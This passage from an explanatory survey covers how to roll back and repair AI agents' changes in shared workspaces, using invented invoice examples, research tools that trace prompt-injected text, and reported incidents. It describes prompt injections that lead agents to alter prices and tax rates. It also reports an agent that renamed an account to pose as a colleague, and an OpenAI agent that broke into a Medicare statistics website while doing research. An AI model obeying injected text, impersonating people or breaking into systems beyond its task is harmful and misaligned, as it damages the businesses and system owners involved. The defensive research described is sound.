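In tests on system and database administration, Planarian added 1–3% to the time needed for a task. Agents also used it to try different approaches. In a Mario game, an agent that could return to earlier statepoints scored 15 times as high as one that couldn't. Returning to earlier statepoints is useful for agents that learn by trial and error, but the game result is little evidence of how well Planarian can repair damage that affects other people.

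Planarian assumes that nobody else changes the data that the agent uses. If a clerk raised the pump's price to $105 after the agent's mistake, a rollback would presumably overwrite the new price with $100. This would not happen under the rule from database repair, which restores a value only if it still comes from the action being undone.

### When someone notices the harm days later

These systems mostly undo a task while it is running or soon after it ends. Intrusion recovery starts later, when someone finds a harmful action that other people's work already depends on.

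Suppose a prompt injection makes the small firm's agent change the pump price to $10 on Monday. The task ends without an error, and nobody notices the price until Thursday, after the clerk has produced the $200 invoice.

- **Atomix** made the change final on Monday, when the task committed.
- **Cordon** might have blocked the change on Monday. If it didn't, it has a record of the change but no automatic way to undo it.
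- **RAC** starts a rollback when it detects a failure, and here every tool call succeeded. WSO2 says that RAC needs some other method to detect mistakes of this kind.
- **Planarian** could return to a statepoint from before the change, if it still had one. That would also undo everything else the agent had done since Monday.

None of them would correct the invoice, because the clerk's work did not pass through the agent's tools. Cordon records which results depend on which, but only within a task. Retro or Warp would have traced the false price to the invoice if the firm had run the invoicing program on a system they recorded.

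Keeping logs longer would help, but many compensating actions expire. A hotel that refunds a booking on Monday may refuse on Thursday, and nobody can cancel a flight that has left. In a workspace that people share with an agent, later work can build on a mistake within minutes.

Research on agents has paid little attention to rollback of any kind. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed a selection of 435 works from the literature related to agents that keep information from one task to the next, and they call rollback the rarest capability. The works deal more with storing and retrieving information than with governing, recovering or giving it up.

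### Services that could undo a whole task

An agent's framework can do only as much as outside services allow. Mraz and colleagues therefore propose that the services themselves support undo, in five ways:

- **Task identifiers.** Each request carries the identifier of the agent's task. The service passes it on to any other service it calls, and can later revert everything done under that identifier.
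- **Provisional changes.** A change takes effect only when the agent's framework confirms it, or else comes with a compensating action.
- **Conditions.** A request can depend on earlier data still being correct, for example "order 20 pumps if the price is still $100".
- **Labels.** The service declares whether each operation only reads data, is safe to repeat or can be reversed, and if so, how.
- **Branches.** An agent can work on its own copy of the data and merge it later.

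With task identifiers, the firm could ask its supplier to revert everything the agent did in one faulty task, without listing the individual orders. Aire's repair messages worked similarly for single requests, but both sides had to run Aire.

The proposal also covers work that depends on the faulty task. The framework would record each task's *footprint*, meaning everything it read and wrote, then undo the faulty task and any tasks that had read its results while the rest continued. This applies the dependency graph from intrusion recovery to agents. It also shares the familiar weakness of false dependencies, because the framework would count everything an agent sees as something it read. If an agent opened the whole price list to look up a hose, its task would be treated as depending on the false pump price and would be undone too.

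Mraz and colleagues have not built such a service, and they leave open how long it should keep a change provisional. Agents' tasks can run for hours, so cancelling unconfirmed changes too early will interrupt legitimate work. If the service waits for days, other customers cannot rely on what they see. Either way, the supplier would probably have confirmed Monday's orders long before anyone noticed the wrong price on Thursday.

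## Undoing one AI agent's changes in a workspace shared with people

When an agent works in a company's shared files and databases, employees and other agents build on its changes. If one of the agent's changes turns out to be wrong, the company faces the same problem as after a break-in.

### Forty invoices at the wrong tax rate

In this invented example, a company keeps its tax rate, payment terms and bank details in a settings file, and takes a snapshot of the whole workspace every night. On Tuesday at 9:00, a prompt injection in a web page causes an agent to change the tax rate from 20% to 2%. At 10:00, an employee fixes an unrelated bug in the customer search page. At 11:00, a second agent runs the company's invoicing program, which issues 40 invoices of €100 net each, 25 for taxable goods and 15 for exempt goods. The second agent emails ten of the taxed invoices to customers. In the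 afternoon, an accountant notices the wrong tax rate.

Each taxed invoice comes to €102 instead of €120, so the company has undercharged by 25 × €18 = €450. The exempt invoices are correct.

| Method | Bug fix | 15 exempt invoices | 25 taxed invoices | The 10 customers with emailed invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the snapshot | lost | lost | lost | hold invoices the company has no record of |
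| Remove everything tainted | kept | lost | lost | hold invoices the company has no record of |
| Re-execute with an equivalence check | kept | kept | redone at €120 | receive a correction of €18 each |

Taint removal keeps the bug fix because the employee never opened the settings file. It also removes all 40 invoices because the invoicing program read the file for each one, even though the dependency is false for the exempt invoices.

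Re-execution starts at the attack action, the first agent's write to the settings file, and restores the 20% rate. For each invoice, the equivalence check then compares the values of the settings it used before the repair with their values after it. The exempt invoices used only the payment terms and bank details, which the repair didn't change, so they stay. The taxed invoices used the rate, so the program recalculates them. If the check compared the whole file, all 40 invoices would fail it, and the program would needlessly recalculate 15 correct ones.

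Each of the ten emailed invoices needs a compensating action, in this case a message asking the customer for the missing €18 (€180 in total). The repair program also has to give each redone invoice its old number and avoid emailing the ten customers a second full invoice.

### When a language model writes the invoices

Now suppose there is no invoicing program, and the second agent's model writes each invoice itself with the whole settings file in its context. A programmer could read an invoicing program's code and see that exempt invoices never use the tax rate, but a model has no such visible rule. It computes each piece of text from everything in its context, so any line of the file may have affected any part of any invoice. If the agent writes all 40 invoices in one session, the earlier ones are also in the context, and the wrong rate can spread through them to later ones.

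Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, distinguish three ways in which a text can influence an agent's later actions:

- **Through content.** The text reappears, perhaps in other words. Here, the invoice states a tax of 2%.
- **Through control.** The text changes what the agent does without reappearing. Suppose invoices above €110 need a manager's approval. At €102, the agent sends the invoice without asking, and the missing request leaves no text to trace.
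- **Through memory.** The agent saves something from the text and uses it in a later session.

The simplest rule is to assume that an action depends on any untrusted text the agent read before it. Cai and colleagues tested FIDES, a system that works roughly this way, on 400 scenarios, in half of which the untrusted text influenced the agent's action. FIDES missed 92 of those 200 cases and raised a false alarm in 106 of the other 200, which is about as accurate as guessing at random. However, its designers built it to block risky actions in advance, not to reconstruct afterwards what caused them.

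Cai and colleagues' own system, NeuroTaint, analyses the log after a run:

1. It builds a dependency graph of the agent's tool calls and keeps the taint on anything the agent saves to memory.
2. For each sensitive action, such as sending an email, it compares the action's inputs with the untrusted texts that could have reached it. It looks for shared wording first and then for similar meaning.
3. If nothing matches, it asks a language model whether the agent would have taken the same action with a neutral placeholder in place of the untrusted text.

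With GPT-4.1 mini running the agents, NeuroTaint had a precision of 92.1% and a recall of 93.5%. It missed 13 cases and raised 16 false alarms. Most misses involved text that the agent had reworded several times or retrieved from memory. Most false alarms came from outputs that only shared a topic with the untrusted text, or that the model could have written from general knowledge. The analysis added a quarter of a second per run.

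Recall fell to between 52% and 55% when two stronger models from early 2026 ran the agents. Cai and colleagues attribute the drop to the models not following some of the planted instructions, which left no influence to detect. The scoring counted those cases as misses, so the figures don't show how well NeuroTaint works with such models.

If the results for GPT-4.1 mini carried over to the invoices, NeuroTaint would find about 23 of the 25 wrong ones and wrongly mark one of the 15 exempt ones. An accountant could easily check that list. But if a workspace had 1,000 later actions and only ten depended on the mistake, NeuroTaint would, at the same rates, find nine of those ten and also mark about 80 harmless actions.

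Another limitation of the placeholder test is that it shows whether the agent needed the setting at all, not whether changing it from 2% back to 20% would affect what the agent did, which is what matters for repair. For example, an agent might check that a tax rate exists before it writes a tax-exempt invoice. Removing the rate would stop that agent, but correcting it would make no difference. A repair program could instead run the agent again with the corrected file, which would also avoid relying on another model's prediction.

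Asking the agent to list its sources does not fully solve the problem either. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from anything that merely influenced it. For example, a false memory record can cause an action without supporting it. The citations used to repair an agent's memory mostly record support, so an agent that cites the settings file for a €2 tax may cite nothing for its decision not to ask the manager.

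### Comparing two runs of a model

A model rarely writes an invoice the same way twice, because of random word choices and hardware rounding, so comparing the full text would mark all 40 invoices as changed. Comparing the inputs would do the same, because every input includes the settings file, which has changed.

The check can instead compare the parts of the output that matter, as Zheng and colleagues propose for tool calls in ACRFence. For one of the taxed invoices, the comparison might look like this:

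| Part of the invoice | Original | Second run | Real change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and net amount | Novak, €100 | Novak, €100 | no |
| Tax | €2 | €20 | yes |
| Total | €102 | €120 | yes |
| Greeting | "Dear Ms Novak" | "Hello Ms Novak" | no |

For an exempt invoice, only the greeting would differ. The company should then keep the original, since a colleague or customer may already have seen it, and discard the second version.

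Someone has to choose which parts to compare, and the check will miss damage elsewhere in the text. For example, a model that has the whole settings file in its context might add a note to an exempt invoice saying that taxable goods carry a 2% tax. The amounts would match, so the check would keep the invoice and its false note. Searching the kept invoices for the false value would catch this note, but not one that called the tax "very low this year".

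The fields can also vary between runs. Suppose the model usually gives customers 14 days to pay but occasionally gives them 30. If the second run of an exempt invoice produces 30, the tax rate is probably not the cause. Shafique and colleagues dealt with similar variation in ordinary programs by repeating a session several times before changing its input. The company could write each invoice five times with the false rate and five times with the correct one, then compare the two sets. That would take 400 runs for 40 invoices, so it may make sense only for doubtful cases.

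Giving the model less to decide would be easier. If the agent has to request the tax rate through a tool call, the log shows which invoices used it. If an ordinary program then calculates the tax and the model writes only the covering letter, the amounts are the same every time. This restores most of the precision of the first version of the example, although the model could still request a rate it doesn't need.

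### Tracing an incident to its source

The log in the example leads directly to the first agent's write to the settings file. Undoing that write corrects the rate, but the web page that misled the agent is still there, and the agent may read it again the next day.

*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes Origin, a tool for finding where malicious text entered an agent application. These applications usually log broad steps, such as planning a piece of research, but the text enters through a specific function call in the code, which may not appear in the log.

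In the main example, a user of GPT-Researcher, an application that gathers sources and writes reports, complains about false information in one report. An analyst can use the log to rule out a manipulated website and an invention by the model, which leaves a poisoned document in the user's own collection as the remaining explanation. But the program contains 1,895 calls that could bring in outside text, and the analyst can eliminate only 377 of them using the log. Checking the other 1,518 by hand would take hours.

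Origin analyses the application's code and groups its functions by whether they take in outside information, plan and act, recall stored information or assemble prompts for the model. It also works out how data can flow between them. The analyst first asks a broad question, such as where stored documents can reach a prompt that leads to an action. A second query narrows the answer to individual variables.

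Cai and colleagues used Origin on eight attacks against five applications and found the correct entry point every time, with two to four queries per attack. After the first query, the analyst had to inspect only 6% to 36% of the data flow. They also gave three standard code-analysis tools the correct entry point, so the tools only had to confirm the path from there. Two failed in all eight cases, and the third partly succeeded in one.

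One attack spanned two sessions. The application saved the attacker's chat message in its history and later retrieved it while answering another user. The analyst connected the sessions through the database table they shared.

Origin identifies a line of code, such as the one that loads documents. To learn which of several hundred documents is poisoned, the analyst needs a log of that call's inputs. Without that log, Origin can only show the developers where to add logging for next time. A repair program would then have no attack action to start from, because it needs the specific event.

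Origin also covers only applications whose code sets the order of the steps. Cai and colleagues say that most existing applications work this way, but the agents in the invoice example choose their own next steps, so the code alone isn't enough to identify which tool brought in the malicious text.

For such agents, an investigator can read the log of tool calls backwards, much as BackTracker did with system calls, and test each text the agent had read before the harmful action. The search may have to go far back in the log. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed agent runs and found that the error typically entered in the first fifth of the run, and the symptom typically appeared about two-thirds of the run's length later. In 37 of the 88 runs where they could compare their results with human labels, the error began before the step that people had marked as decisive. But in 72% of the failed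 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure occurred. The agents rarely acted on this evidence, but it would help an investigator.

### What rewinding an agent restores

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves an agent's context and workspace files at each decision the model makes. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier checkpoint and write a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the context and files from that checkpoint and adds the note, so the agent doesn't repeat the same attempt.

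In one test, an agent had to repair a software library and list a set of data files without changing six that had been deliberately damaged. It ran the listing program with the wrong setting, which overwrote all six. With AgentRewind, it returned to just before that step, kept its repairs to the library and finished the task. An agent without AgentRewind tried to recreate the damaged files but couldn't match the originals. Another, which started over after each failure, had not succeeded after 26 restarts.

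On 82 engineering tasks with GPT-5.4, AgentRewind raised the success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. When it restored the agent's context but not the files, success fell to 43.9%, lower than with no rewinding. The agent then had no record of changes still in its workspace.

AgentRewind does not undo network requests or calls to outside services. In the invoice example, it could restore the settings file, but the ten emails and the second agent's work would remain. In the tests, the agent learned which requirement it had failed to meet, whereas the first agent in the example finished without any sign of trouble. No colleagues edited the same files during the tests, so the results don't show whether a rewind would preserve the employee's bug fix.

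*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) deals with *drift*, in which an agent silently departs from its task. A separate detector must first suggest where the drift began. From there, a small language model works backward through the log, judging whether each step served the task, and stops when it finds several good steps in a row.

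If the agent only read data while it was straying from its task, the system rolls back the agent's message history, adds a warning in case the misleading text is still there, and lets the agent try again. If the agent changed anything, the system passes the case to a person, along with a report.

In tests on 40 tasks in simulated apps, an agent using the older model GPT-4o achieved 35.3% of its goals. A planted instruction reduced this to zero, and the recovery system brought it back to 27.5%. The tests covered only cases where the agent had drifted but changed nothing. The first agent in the invoice example changed a file, so the system would hand the problem to the accountant, which is safe but leaves the whole repair to be done by hand.

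Wang and colleagues describe a change that outlasts the agent's work. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the agent's state would not have restored the account's old name.

### Undo in Cursor

Cursor is a code editor in which several AI agents can work at once. Zheng and colleagues collected four user reports which, in their summary, describe its undo function reverting the work of unrelated agents. In one, *In 2.0 undo checkpoint is not agent-independent* (2025), a user had two agents editing different documents, and undoing one agent's changes also undid the recent changes of every other active agent. Someone replying on the forum called this a critical regression and suggested installing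 a newer version.

A later report, *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents* (2026), describes the opposite problem in a test version of Cursor. The main agent had passed part of its task to subagents working under it. Rolling back removed only the main agent's changes, so the user had to undo the subagents' changes by hand. This is a false negative, whereas the earlier problem was a false positive. Both reports are individual complaints, so they don't show how common either problem is.

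Correctly recording which agent made each change would prevent both faults, but it would not repair the invoices. Undoing everything the first agent did would restore the 20% tax rate but leave the 25 wrong invoices, which the second agent issued. Undoing the second agent's work too would delete the 15 correct invoices along with the wrong ones. The labels help to find where the damage began, but the repair program still needs the dependencies between changes to trace how it spread.

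People and agents may also edit the same file. Suppose an employee changes the payment terms in the settings file at noon. Restoring the morning's version would erase that change, so the program should restore only the line with the tax rate. If the accountant has already corrected that line, the program should leave it alone, as in database repair.

### Easier and harder than a human intruder

An agent's actions are easier to record than an intruder's because every tool call passes through the framework that runs the agent, and the framework can log each call with the agent's name and task. It can also save everything the model read, which no log can do for a person, but this record doesn't show which parts affected the agent's actions.

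Legitimate work is also easier to re-execute when an agent did it. Retro needed people to repeat their login sessions, and Warp needed a browser extension to imitate what users had done. A company can rerun an agent's task without asking anybody.

A list of tool calls can still leave out much of what happened. A single command may start another program that changes hundreds of files. The design for ACRFence therefore includes monitoring inside the operating system. The log also has to be stored where the agent cannot change it, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that few of the systems they surveyed were reported to have any protection against tampering.

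An agent's speed makes repair harder. A clerk might need a day to write 40 invoices, while an agent could write them in minutes, so more work can build on a mistake before anyone notices. Agents can redo the invoices just as quickly, but they can't take back emails that customers have read. Delaying emails by an hour would help only if somebody checked them before they went out.

Shared credentials also make an agent's changes hard to identify. If an agent uses an employee's account, an outside service records both of their actions under the employee's name. Warp had this problem with the attacker's script that ran in Alice's browser. If several agents share one access key, the service's records don't distinguish their actions either. The company's own log may do so if it covers every agent that uses the key, but giving each agent its own account would be more reliable.

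Good logs are also of little use if nobody looks at them in time. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages released by the Australian government:

| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
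|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal agent, asked to research medical spending, breaks into the website | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |

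The agent read parts of the site's program files and settings, retrieved non-public data, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or deleted anything. So there was little to roll back, and no repair could undo the agent's reading of the data. The agency still had to close the security hole and check OpenAI's account of the damage.

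OpenAI had the record of its agent's actions in Services Australia's damaged system. It found the breach only when it reviewed billions of past test and training runs. Until OpenAI sent the email, the agency apparently had no reason to search its own logs. Under the 90-day log-retention policy that Kutscher describes, the agency's records of the breach would have expired on 17 September, two days after its staff confirmed the vulnerability.

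The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that new Australian rules may require AI companies to report breaches by their products. Such a rule could shorten delays like the four weeks or more that OpenAI took to notify the agency. It would not shorten the time taken to discover a breach, which in this case may have been as long as 54 days.
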